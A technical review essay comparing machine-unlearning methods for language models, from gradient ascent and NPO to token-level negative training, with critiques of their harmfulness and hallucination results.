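The best-known claim about the method is that it aligns a model better than RLHF "with just 2% of its computational time". The claim is based on a comparison using OPT-1.3B, the smallest of the three models, on a single A100 graphics processor. Yao and colleagues ran the full RLHF procedure (supervised fine-tuning, reward model training, then reinforcement learning) on PKU-SafeRLHF with mostly default settings. Their chart of running times extends to eight hours, so 2% would be less than ten minutes.

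| Method | Harmful answers, unseen prompts | Diversity, unseen prompts | Score on normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38% | 0.81 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| With mismatch loss | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |

Gradient ascent produced fewer harmful answers, and there is no reason to doubt the difference in computing time. "Better alignment" is harder to accept, because that description requires counting a blank answer as equal to a helpful refusal. RLHF trains a model to give answers people prefer, while plain gradient ascent trains it to avoid certain answers, and their diversity scores of 0.88 and 0.10, respectively, reflect that difference. The version with the mismatch loss comes closer to RLHF on these measures, though its substitute answers were unrelated to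 the questions. In their conference slides, Yao and colleagues more cautiously describe the performance as "comparable".

The figure also leaves out labelling and the search for good settings, and it comes from one small model. Most importantly, it compares unlearning with RLHF, which takes a lot of compute. Yao and colleagues say unlearning takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, so it has no obvious compute advantage over training on a few hundred refusals. The supervised fine-tuning in the table did leave 38% of answers harmful, but it was the first stage of RLHF, not dedicated refusal training.

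### Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point

Yao and colleagues found that OPT-1.3B still gave harmful answers after about 200 batches of gradient ascent, even though its loss on the harmful answers had risen to about 60. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches. Their code averages the loss over the tokens of an answer, so a loss of 60 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10⁻²⁶ per token, low enough to suggest that the model had completely forgotten the answers by batch 200.

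The likely explanation is that the loss measures the probability of particular answers in particular words. Training can make one set of insults almost impossible while the model still produces others. Yao and colleagues advise continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss has become abnormally high. But continuing risks further damage to the rest of the model's behaviour, and the loss does not show when to stop.

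Their code sets a limit of 1,000 training steps and is also meant to stop when the loss on harmful answers reaches 100. However, it compares 100 with the negative of the loss, which can never be greater than zero, so the second limit never takes effect. In practice, training ends after a number of steps chosen in advance.

Ordinary training slows down by itself as the model learns the correct answer. A model gives every token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, training pushes its score up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99.

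Gradient ascent applies the same force downwards. At p = 0.99 it barely moves the score, which is one reason Yao and colleagues added the mismatch loss, because training on other answers can start to shift a token with such a high probability. As p approaches zero, the downward force approaches 1. Training therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model has already stopped producing, and every push changes weights the model also uses for other text.

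In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained a Llama 2 chat model on the whole collection and then tried to make it forget some of the authors. When they removed 1% of the data, gradient ascent came closest to the desired result at the sixth step and then deteriorated drastically, which they call catastrophic collapse. The best step to stop at varied from case to case without a recognisable pattern, so a developer would struggle to choose it.

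### A brake on the update

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negative preference optimisation, or NPO. They derived it from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. NPO drops the better answer and keeps the part of the formula that applies to the worse one:

loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

Here π is the probability that the new model assigns to the whole unwanted answer, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is a positive number chosen by the developer. Before training, π equals π₀, so with β at 0.1 the loss is 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. As the answer becomes less likely, the loss approaches zero but cannot go below it, whereas the gradient-ascent loss can keep falling without limit.

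The effect on training is easiest to see in the size of each update. NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but multiplies the push by a weight:

weight = 2 / (1 + e^(βd))

Here d is how far the answer's log-probability has fallen since training began. Gradient ascent always has a weight of 1, but the NPO weight shrinks quickly as d grows when β is 0.1.

| Fall in the answer's log-probability | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO |
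|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00009 |

For an answer of 50 tokens, a fall of 50 in natural log-probability means the average token has dropped to about 37% of its earlier probability. At that point NPO has almost stopped lowering the answer's probability. A smaller β delays this slowdown, and as β approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent.

NPO keeps moving the weights away from their original values, but more and more slowly. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a simple classifier whose forget examples have little in common. Under gradient ascent, the distance between the new and original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO it grows with the logarithm of that number, so going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds only about as much distance as going from 100 to 1,000. Language models are far more complicated than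 this classifier, but the experiments showed the same contrast. NPO's results levelled off after several passes through the data, while those of gradient ascent collapsed.

NPO also left the models able to write coherently. Zhang and colleagues asked for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, whom the model was supposed to forget. The correct answer was Hina Ameen. After gradient ascent with coherence data, the model printed "narr narr narr". After NPO with the same data, it named a different author in a complete sentence. That fits their aim of imitating a model that had never seen the biographies, but it is a poor outcome for a developer who also wants to reduce hallucinations, because the model replaced a true name with an invented one.

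Coherence data remained useful. When Zhang and colleagues increased its weight from 0 to 2 in a test that removed 10% of the authors, the model forgot better and kept more of its other abilities. They suspect that this data preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it. Forgetting became worse at a weight of 5. They also found coherence data more important for larger forget sets.

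NPO makes smaller updates once the answers in the forget set have become unlikely, which may be too early for harmful answers. Yao and colleagues' model was still giving harmful answers when the probability of the training examples was extremely small. Stopping early protects the model's other abilities but might leave harmful answers in different words untouched. Tests on invented biographies cannot settle this, because each biography contains a limited number of facts.

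### Teaching harm and then subtracting it

In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) avoid gradient ascent on harmful answers by deliberately making the model worse and then reversing the change. Their method, selective knowledge negation unlearning (SKU), uses the same two datasets as Yao and colleagues.

The first stage trains a deliberately bad model, with weights θ(bad), in three ways. The model learns to give the harmful answers in PKU-SafeRLHF. It also learns to answer harmful prompts with harmful answers taken from other prompts, which exposes it to a wider range of harm. Finally, training pushes its predictions on normal questions away from the original model's.

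The second stage is simple arithmetic on the weights:

θ(new) = θ(original) − (θ(bad) − θ(original))

If a weight was 0.50 in the original model and 0.53 in the bad model, the method subtracts the difference of 0.03 from the original weight to get 0.47. It assumes that if moving the weights one way makes the model more harmful, moving them equally far the other way makes it less harmful.

Liu and colleagues compared SKU with the earlier methods, using GPT-4 to judge whether answers were harmful. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B. A very high perplexity indicates that the output is gibberish.

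| Method | Harmful answers, unseen prompts | Perplexity, normal prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | 19.8 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 1% | above 1,000 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatch loss | 5% | above 1,000 |
| Subtracting simple harmful training | 39% | 72.2 |
| SKU | 3.5% | 24.9 |

SKU removed nearly as many harmful answers as gradient ascent and left the model able to write fluent sentences. The results for OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 13B were similar, with 4% harmful answers in both cases. Using the same datasets as Yao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that both versions of gradient ascent produced gibberish. This casts doubt on Yao and colleagues' finding that their models stayed at a similar level on normal questions. The damage from gradient ascent apparently depends a great deal on the details of a run.

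Most of SKU's success came from training on the mismatched harmful answers. Without that part, the harmful rate for Llama 2 7B was 32%, not much better than when subtracting the weight changes from simple training on harmful answers. Varied harmful answers seem to give a better estimate of the direction in which to move the weights. This variety adds no labelling cost, because it comes from shuffling existing answers among prompts.

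Pushing the bad model away from normal behaviour also helped, since perplexity rose from 24.9 to 30.5 without it. Liu and colleagues reason that the subtraction reverses the damage to normal behaviour, but that explanation is incomplete. The KL divergence from the original model is zero at the original weights and grows about equally whether a small change is added or subtracted, so subtracting a change that damages normal behaviour does not by itself bring the model closer to the original.

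Low perplexity also does not show that the answers are correct. SKU's answers to normal prompts scored −1.21 for similarity to the original model's answers, while the original model compared with itself scored 0.85. SKU's answers were fluent but had changed considerably. Liu and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

### Stricter tests in 2025

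Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, object to counting blank or irrelevant text as a success, arguing that an assistant that answers this way is neither honest nor pleasant to use. In their tests, only a direct refusal counts as a safe response to a harmful prompt. They also check whether the model refuses harmless requests and whether it keeps its knowledge and its ability to reason, read, do mathematics and follow instructions. The tests use 18 datasets and ten kinds of jailbreak.

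They applied seven unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and methods that subtract weights, to three models already trained for instructions or chat. The forget set contained 1,400 harmful examples, and TruthfulQA again supplied the normal data. They stopped each run when the model could no longer give meaningful answers to a separate set of prompts. This is a practical way to decide when to stop, but it requires someone to monitor the output.

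The gradient-based methods improved safety the most, but across the methods, greater safety came with considerably more refusals of harmless requests and a decline in general ability. Refusal training also makes models refuse more harmless requests, so unlearning does not avoid this problem by leaving out the written refusals. The models in this study could already refuse, which probably explains why training on harmful answers alone could make them refuse more often. The untrained models in Yao and colleagues' experiments had not learned to refuse.

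*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) returns to using good answers. It argues that suitable coherence data is often hard to find and that available data may have little to do with the forget set, so its method matches each unwanted example with several normal ones on a similar subject. Where a suitable collection exists, the method selects the closest examples from it, or uses "I don't know" if nothing is close enough. Without such a collection, GPT-4o-mini writes the normal examples. A single setting determines how much they count, and setting it to zero gives gradient ascent.

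The gains varied by model. Pang and colleagues used TOFU's measure of forgetting, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model with one that never saw the data. When they removed data about 1% of TOFU's fictional authors from OPT-2.7B, the score rose from 0.05 with gradient ascent to 0.40 with the best setting, while general ability fell slightly. For Llama 2 7B, the best score was 0.007, the same as with gradient ascent. The best setting also differed between models, so a developer would have to search for it for each one. Generating matched examples takes little work for a small forget set, but the number needed grows with each example to be removed.

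None of these changes ensures that the harmful knowledge is gone. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* reports hundreds of small experiments, run over eight months, that compared many loss functions and ways of changing a model's weights. Almost every method produced a high loss on the forget set, but further fine-tuning typically restored the model's accuracy on that material almost immediately. The paper interprets this as evidence that the methods had only hidden the material. Hiding it may be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers and controls who can fine-tune it, but offers much less protection once anyone can download the weights and continue the training.

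## Unlearning hallucinated answers

Yao and colleagues applied their three-part loss to hallucinations, and the measured hallucination rate fell by about four fifths on questions the models had never seen. One would expect unlearning to generalize less well to new false answers than to new harmful ones, because a wrong birthday and a wrong highway number, for example, have nothing in common except being wrong. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to the models learning which style of question to leave unanswered.

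### False answers written by ChatGPT

Yao and colleagues took their forget set from *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a collection of hallucinated text. Li, Cheng and colleagues built its question-and-answer part from 10,000 items in HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that each require several facts. They told ChatGPT to write two plausible false answers to each question and then pick the better one. For a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the correct answer is Conservative and the false one is Labour Party.

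The false answers therefore came from ChatGPT, not from the tested models. Yao and colleagues accept this because they treat the examples as samples of hallucination in general. They used 70% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and used TruthfulQA as the coherence data. Each run lasted 1,000 batches of one or two examples, so it covered at most 2,000 false answers.

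They used a language model to measure how similar each output was to the false answer and to the correct one. They counted an output as a hallucination when it was at least 10% more similar to the false answer than to the correct one.

| Model and questions | Original | Fine-tuned on BookCorpus | Plain gradient ascent | With mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, training | 58.5% | 48% | 11% | 15% |
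| OPT-1.3B, unseen | 60% | 46% | 9% | 10.5% |
| OPT-2.7B, training | 60% | 48% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| OPT-2.7B, unseen | 55% | 43.5% | 9% | 12.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, training | 49.5% | 48% | 13% | 11.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, unseen | 45.5% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

After unlearning, the models did no worse on unseen questions than on the ones used in training. Most of the answers Yao and colleagues publish are blank. For example, both versions of OPT-2.7B output only white space when asked whether the poet James Emanuel or the novelist Philip K. Dick lived longer. The scoring rule counts a blank as a success and does not measure how many correct answers the models lost.

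The rule is also unreliable on irrelevant text. After fine-tuning on BookCorpus, OPT-1.3B answered trivia questions with bits of fictional dialogue, yet the rule classed 46% of its replies to unseen questions as hallucinations. Even models that output almost nothing but white space still had a measured hallucination rate of about 9%. Yao and colleagues take the roughly 10% rate that remains after unlearning as a sign that hallucination is harder to unlearn than harmfulness, but some of it may be noise in the measure.

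### The style of the question

Yao and colleagues concede that unlearning a wrong answer to one question seems unlikely to affect the answers to others. They argue that this effect isn't necessary because the model only needs to identify which questions to answer. They say it can do this because the HaluEval questions are "intentionally misleading" and the TruthfulQA questions are "benignly straightforward".

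This description nearly reverses the two datasets. HaluEval's questions are ordinary trivia, and only its answers are deceptive. TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions, and *Provenance* (2024), a paper on automatic fact-checking, uses it to test "tricky or potentially deceptive questions". The explanation still works because the questions do differ in style. HaluEval questions tend to be long and full of names, such as "Filip Chlapík played hockey for his team in what stadium?", while a typical TruthfulQA question asks what happens if you find a penny and pick it up. But it means the models gave no answer to ordinary factual questions and kept answering the ones that invite false answers.

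The models also kept answering the questions falsely. One TruthfulQA question asks which disease a person can cure by touch. After gradient ascent, OPT-2.7B answered that the blood of Christ "can cure us of anything". The version trained with the mismatch loss answered that it had cured the disease by touching people with pure water. The coherence loss makes such answers likely because it preserves the original model's misconceptions along with its knowledge.

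Yao and colleagues warn about models that react only to the format of a prompt, and their warning applies equally to the prompt's style. Apart from style, the models may have had little to learn from the false answers. ChatGPT wrote the false answers, but when Li and colleagues showed it either the correct or the false answer to a question, it judged correctly whether the answer was true only 62.6% of the time.

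Yao and colleagues did not try a stricter experiment, in which the coherence data would be HotpotQA questions that the model already answers correctly. A question's style would then no longer indicate whether the model should answer it.

The reward-model scores are also weak evidence of ordinary ability. After gradient ascent, OPT-1.3B answered a question about what happens if you tie balloons to your house with text that began "Question the your they the you I you have what I don don", and several of its other answers to normal questions were equally meaningless. Yet its average score fell only from −3.60 to −3.92, and Llama 2 7B's score rose from −3.47 to −2.58. Because OPT-1.3B's score fell so little when it produced gibberish, the scores cannot establish that the other models kept their abilities.

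The experiment is good evidence that gradient ascent can stop a model from answering a recognisable type of question, but it provides no evidence that the method removed any false information from the models. Yao and colleagues conclude that the goal should be to reduce hallucination on questions like those in the forget set, not to eliminate it in general.

### Checking a description against the picture

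Models that describe pictures offer a better test, because their statements can be checked against the picture. These models often mention objects that are not in the picture. In one example from *EFUF* (Xing, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a description adds lowered landing gear to a photograph of an airliner. The paper presents a way to find such errors automatically and unlearn only the part of the description that contains them.

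The model first describes many photographs, and a second language model lists the objects in each description. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, then compares each object's name with different parts of the photograph and keeps the highest score. An object counts as real if it scores above 32 and as invented if it scores below 23.

Xing and colleagues chose these thresholds after labelling the objects in 200 descriptions by hand. At most 1.6% of the objects scoring above 32 were invented, and at most 2.3% of those scoring below 23 were real. The labels are this accurate partly because objects with scores in between, which are harder to classify, get no label. For one of the two models the team examined, the average scores of both real objects (28.3) and invented ones (25.4) fall in that unlabelled range.

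Training then combines three losses:

L = L(real) + 0.3 × L(invented) + 0.2 × L(whole)

L(real) is the ordinary loss on clauses that mention a real object, L(invented) is the gradient-ascent loss on clauses that mention an invented one, and L(whole) is the ordinary loss on complete descriptions with a high average score. The last two numbers are weights that Xing and colleagues chose by experiment. Training changes only the layers that connect the image to the language model.

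People checked 100 descriptions from each model for invented objects. The table also shows the models' scores on yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains and GPT-4's rating of how much of the picture each description covered.

| Model | Descriptions with an invented object | Score on object questions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4 | 69% → 45% | 81.0 → 82.3 | 86.7 → 87.5 |
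| LLaVA | 42% → 24% | 85.3 → 85.9 | 93.7 → 93.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 60% → 46% | 88.5 → 90.7 | 91.1 → 90.0 |
| ShareGPT4V | 31% → 14% | 87.8 → 88.1 | 89.6 → 91.1 |

The models invented objects much less often and lost little of their general ability. LLaVA's scores on three tests of visual questions and reasoning changed by half a point or less, and its score on a fourth fell from 1,491 to 1,468. Training MiniGPT4 took three hours on one A100 processor, compared with 8 to 20 hours for several methods based on human preferences or on pairs of better and worse answers.

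Scores on object questions rose by only 0.3 to 2.2 points. This suggests that the models mainly became less likely to mention objects they had little evidence for, and did not get much better at recognizing what was in a picture.

The coherence data was essential here too. Without the loss on whole descriptions, MiniGPT4 described nonexistent objects in 39% of its descriptions instead of 45%, but its writing broke into fragments. Similarly, when the weight on gradient ascent was raised from 0.3 to 0.4, ShareGPT4V began to lose its ability to write long, informative sentences.

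### Keeping invented objects from coming back

Developers often fine-tune a model again after unlearning, which can undo its effect. Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* by training unlearned models on up to 140 of the examples that had originally led to hallucinations. They compared EFUF with their own method, SARE, which uses the same automatic labels and about 30,000 training examples. The table gives the share of descriptions with an invented object, first by an automatic check against a fixed list of object types and then by human judgement.

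| Method | LLaVA, automatic | LLaVA, human | mPLUG-Owl, automatic | mPLUG-Owl, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.4% | 42% | 69.6% | 60% |
| EFUF | 41.8% | 24% | 43.6% | 46% |
| EFUF, then 140 examples | 48.9% | 29% | 59.1% | 53% |
| SARE | 34.4% | 21% | 37.3% | 38% |
| SARE, then 140 examples | 34.6% | 21% | 45.8% | 42% |

Fang and colleagues say that EFUF's hallucination rate returned to its original level. The automatic check supports this for LLaVA, but the human check shows that LLaVA kept most of its improvement. SARE held up better on both checks. After ordinary fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples from the original training data, which is closer to what a developer would do, LLaVA's hallucination rate by the automatic check was 37.9% with SARE and 48.2% with EFUF.

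SARE prepares the model for later changes to its weights. At each step, it works out the small change that would bring invented objects back fastest:

ε = ρ × ∇L(invented) / ‖∇L(invented)‖

The fraction gives the direction of that change, and ρ, set to 0.05, gives its size. The method temporarily adds ε to the weights and calculates the gradient for suppressing invented objects at the shifted weights. It then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient along with the usual ones for real objects and whole descriptions. The suppression should therefore still work if later training moves the weights a little. Each step takes about 7% longer than in EFUF.

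The coverage of the descriptions fell by about 1.5 points in both models. mPLUG-Owl's score on object questions also fell, from 85.6 to 82.3, while LLaVA's rose slightly. The method is sensitive to its settings. In separate runs on LLaVA, doubling ρ to 0.10 lowered the score on object questions from 85.9 to 70.6, and at 0.15 the method barely reduced hallucination. A developer would need some reliably labelled pictures to find a setting that works.

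Both methods deal only with errors about whether an object is present. Fang and colleagues say that existing automatic scores are too poor at fine detail to label errors about an object's colour or position, so the main obstacle to extending the method is a lack of labelled data.

### Tracing unsupported statements inside the model

A text-only answer has no picture to check it against, so Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, use a trusted collection of documents instead. Their method, HGU, has four steps:

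1. It selects the 512 questions on which the model is most uncertain and the documents give the least support, then generates an answer to each.
2. A verifier model compares short stretches of each answer with the documents. HGU also runs the model eight times with parts of it randomly switched off, to see how much probability it gives each token on average. It flags tokens that combine weak support with low average probability.
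3. For each neuron (a small unit inside the model), HGU multiplies its activity by the effect that a small change in that activity would have on a flagged token's probability. It picks the 1% of neurons in each layer with the highest totals.
4. It attaches a gate to each of these neurons, which can reduce the neuron's output by anything from nothing to all of it. Training adjusts the gates to make the flagged tokens less likely, while the KL divergence keeps the model's other answers close to the original.

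The original weights never change. A model with seven billion of them needs only about 3,500 to 4,600 gates.

The method doesn't need people to label the answers, but it depends on the documents and the verifier. Zhang and colleagues scored the results with a different verifier from the one used to choose the training targets. The share of unsupported text fell from 27.1% to 11.8%. It was 13.7% when they removed 40% of the evidence used to find the targets, and 14.5% when 20% of the evidence was contradictory or out of date. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell from 58.6% to 57.7%.

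Most of their other tests measure the removal of accurate information, such as hazardous knowledge or the lives of TOFU's fictional authors. When they removed 10% of TOFU, HGU's average score for forgetting and utility was 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the best competing method, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on coherence data. A version of HGU that put its gates on randomly chosen neurons scored 0.72, so HGU's lead depends on using tracing to choose the neurons.

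A more direct test also showed that the chosen neurons affect the unwanted behaviour. Restoring their original activity brought back 62.8% of it, while doing the same for an equal number of other neurons brought back 8.7%. But runs with different random seeds shared only about 43% of their selected neurons, so HGU seems to find places where it can interrupt a false statement rather than the one place where the model stores it.

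Automatic labeling also requires a lot of computing. One run on TOFU took 22.4 hours of processor time. Retrieving evidence, checking answers and tracing neurons took about three quarters of that time, and training the gates took about a tenth.

### When the model never knew the answer

HGU treats a hallucination as a possible sign that the model memorised something wrong. This is true of some hallucinations, such as when a model learns a misconception that many web pages repeat, and unlearning can in principle weaken it. Invented objects in descriptions of pictures may have a similar cause. A model that has often seen bookshelves mentioned in descriptions of rooms may add them to a room that has none. Weakening that association is enough to improve the description, because the model can still describe the rest of the picture.

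When an error comes from missing knowledge, there is no false belief to remove. Making one guess less likely mostly makes the other guesses more likely, as with the wrong birthdays. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may instead require correcting the evidence, retrieving documents or editing the model's knowledge.

Training can still teach a model not to guess. Yao and colleagues' models avoided guessing crudely, by outputting nothing, and it is more useful to train a model to say "I don't know". Neither method gives the model the missing fact. That has to come from a document supplied with the user's question or from training on correct facts, which carries its own risks.

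The two kinds of error are hard to separate automatically because both produce unsupported statements. HGU's second signal may even favour the wrong kind, since it gives more weight to tokens with a low average probability, which are more likely to be guesses than firmly held misconceptions. However, Zhang and colleagues found that their selection included 73.4% of the unsupported statements the model made with high confidence.

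We can't tell from the fall from 27.1% to 11.8% what replaced the unsupported text. Researchers could find out by first asking the model each question many times, as Gekhman and colleagues did, to sort its errors into kinds. After unlearning, they could count how many errors of each kind had become correct answers, no answer or new mistakes. None of these four studies did this.

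## Labelling words instead of whole answers

Gradient ascent on a whole answer also penalises its harmless words. If an article reports that a regulator approved a vaccine on Friday, and the model's summary is "The regulator rejected the vaccine on Friday", only "rejected" is wrong. EFUF narrowed the penalty from a whole picture description to a clause, and labelling each token narrows it further.

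Discarding bad examples has the same fault as penalising them whole, because the harmless words are lost too. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) tried this with T5, a small Google model with 220 million weights that they had trained to summarise news. They removed every training summary containing an invented name and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The share of the model's summaries containing an invented name fell only from 21.3% to 13.6%, yet just 6.7% of its summaries stayed word for word the same.

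### Rescaling what is left

Their alternative is targeted negative training (TNT). The original model generates outputs, an annotator marks the tokens that should not have appeared, and training steers the model towards a target distribution at every position. Where the annotator has marked a token, the target is

target(x) = 0 if x is marked, and p(x) / (1 − u) otherwise

Here p(x) is the original model's probability for token x, and u is the total probability of the marked tokens at that position. Suppose the summary so far ends with "The regulator" and the annotator has marked the word "rejected".

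| Next token | Original | TNT target | Another way to remove "rejected" |
|---|---|---|---|
| rejected | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| approved | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| reviewed | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| praised | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The target keeps the proportions among the remaining tokens, so "approved" is still twice as likely as "reviewed". Of all the distributions that give "rejected" no probability, it has the smallest KL divergence from the original. That divergence is −ln(1 − u), or 0.69 in this example, compared with 1.32 for the distribution in the last column.

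The gradient-ascent loss depends only on the probability of "rejected", so it is the same for both columns. In practice, the freed probability tends to go to the most likely of the other tokens. One step of gradient ascent lowers the marked token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. If training could change the scores directly, a step of size one would raise the ratio of "approved" to "praised" from 6 to 7.7, and later steps would raise it further. A real model's scores all depend on the same weights, so the outcome is even harder to predict. Adding ordinary training on the harmless tokens doesn't determine where the freed probability goes, because that loss applies at other positions.

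For words the annotator has not marked, the TNT target is the original model's distribution. The harmless words in a bad answer therefore serve as coherence data, and TNT does not need a separately collected set. However, this directly protects coherence only on text similar to the model's own outputs on the task.

The loss is the sum of the KL divergences between the target and the new model at every position. One run of a model over a text gives its full distribution at each position, so the program can calculate the loss exactly. As with other uses of the KL divergence, the program also has to run the original model, which stays in memory throughout training.

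Developers can also add marks in any order, as complaints come in. Removing "rejected" today and "praised" next month gives the same target as removing both at once, with "approved" at two thirds and "reviewed" at one third. Corrections lack this property because a good example does not specify how probable it should be.

If "reviewed" is also false and nobody has marked it, the rescaling doubles its target probability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TNT can make similar bad words more common when the annotator has missed them. For an unknown birthday, the target is no better than what perfect gradient ascent would achieve.

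It can also be unclear which tokens to mark when a phrase has several. The first token of an unwanted name may also begin an acceptable one, in which case only a later token should be marked. For simplicity, Zhang and colleagues assumed that every token in a bad phrase is bad, including the first.

### Invented names and insults

They tested TNT on the news summaries and on replies to online comments, using software rather than people to mark the outputs. For the summaries, a program marked only names that did not occur in the article, so it would have missed "rejected" in the example above. For the replies, they trained a classifier on text in which people had marked the toxic words. It scored 65.8 out of 100 on a combined measure of how many toxic words it found and how many of its marks were right.

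Two older losses, gradient ascent and unlikelihood training, were tested for comparison, each combined with ordinary training on the unmarked tokens. Unlikelihood training minimises −ln(1 − p), which cannot fall below zero, where p is the probability of a marked token. Without the ordinary training, both losses made the model produce gibberish within a few steps. The table compares settings that removed at least 75% of the unwanted outputs. BLEU measures how much the new outputs overlap with the original ones, where 100 means no change. The last two columns count obvious faults in the outputs.

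| Task and method | Unwanted outputs | BLEU | Repeated words | Stray question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, original | 21.3% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| TNT | 3.7% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |
| Comments, original | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
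| TNT | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

On toxic comments, TNT was better on every measure. It left about 40% of the replies unchanged, compared with 20% for unlikelihood and 2% for gradient ascent. On invented names, it changed the summaries about as much as unlikelihood did but with fewer faults. The TNT version in that row uses the exact target only at marked positions and ordinary training elsewhere. The versions that keep the model closest to the original did not easily reach such large reductions.

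The larger model tested, PaLM 2 with one billion weights, was harder to change. TNT offered the better trade-off until it had removed about half of the invented names. Beyond that point, the older losses kept the summaries closer to the originals but introduced many more faults. TNT therefore suits modest reductions in a behaviour with little change to the rest of the output, but the experiments give less support for using it to eliminate the behaviour.

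When Zhang and colleagues trained on marked comments written by people, every method disturbed the model more than when they trained on its own marked replies. The labels are therefore partly specific to one model, as were the labels for training on "I don't know".

### The time it takes to mark a word

A labeller who rejects a summary for an invented name has already had to find the name, so marking it should add little work. Zhang and colleagues cite *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), in which people took about as long to label the faulty parts of long answers as to label the whole answers. Fine-tuning on the detailed labels also gave substantially better models.

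That result comes from one question-answering task, and it should carry over best to faults confined to specific words, such as a wrong name or an insult. It is less obvious which words to mark in polite instructions for burglary, because the harm comes from the instructions as a whole rather than from any particular word.

### Letting a program choose the words

Several newer methods choose the words without any word-level labels. They start from a forget set and try to separate the tokens that carry its content from those that serve only a grammatical role.

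*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective Unlearning, which compares two assistant models, one trained on all the data and the other only on the data to be kept. If their probabilities for a token differ by more than a threshold, the token probably carries information found only in the data to be forgotten. The method then applies gradient ascent to that token and up to two neighbours on each side, while training normally on the data to be kept.

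The computing resources needed depend on the assistants. In one version, Wan and colleagues used assistants fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights. In the other, they used simple tables of how often words follow one another, which take up only about 20 megabytes. The tables worked about as well. On TOFU, the collection about invented authors, forgetting was almost complete in both versions. The score for retained knowledge was 0.44 with the tables and 0.48 with the large assistants, compared with 0.39 for gradient ascent on every token with the same ordinary training.

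Results on MUSE-News, a collection of BBC articles, were weaker. The score for retained knowledge fell from 0.55 to 0.20 with the tables, hardly better than the unselective version's 0.17. Three other methods scored between 0.25 and 0.30, but they removed much less of the forget set.

*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* does without assistants by using the model's own uncertainty. After "the capital of", few tokens other than a place name make sense, but many place names do. Entropy measures this spread:

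H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Each token's weight in the forget loss is its entropy divided by the average entropy in the answer. In a four-token answer with entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, the weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 3.2. If the actual next token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 when one other token has the remaining probability and 1.84 when ten others share it equally. A method that used only the actual token's probability would treat these two cases alike. Training already produces the probabilities, so calculating the weights needs no second model or extra run.

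On TOFU, when the models had to forget 10% of the authors, only entropy weighting and NPO made the two smaller Llama models statistically indistinguishable from models that had never seen those authors. NPO also did this for the larger Llama 2 7B, but entropy weighting did not. On the smallest model, entropy weighting reduced utility by 3.5% and NPO reduced it by 6.6%.

The paper also used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. Settings were chosen so that every method left a similar score on the general exam MMLU, about 35% compared with 45% before. With these settings, entropy weighting cut accuracy on the biology questions from 53.0% to 36.5%. This more refined measure of importance had no advantage here over penalising every named entity, which gave the same result on biology and a slightly better one on cybersecurity.

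Entropy can miss a thoroughly memorised fact, because a model may recite it with great confidence and so with low entropy. *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) discusses this problem. Its method, TokenUnlearn, also measures how much the log-probability of each answer token shifts when all the nouns in the question are hidden. If hiding the author's name lowers the probability of "1988" from 0.9 to 0.03, the shift is 3.4. If the probability of "born" falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, the shift is 0.12. The final score puts the shift and entropy on the same scale, then weights them 0.7 and 0.3. By default, training applies the forget loss only to the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens in each answer.

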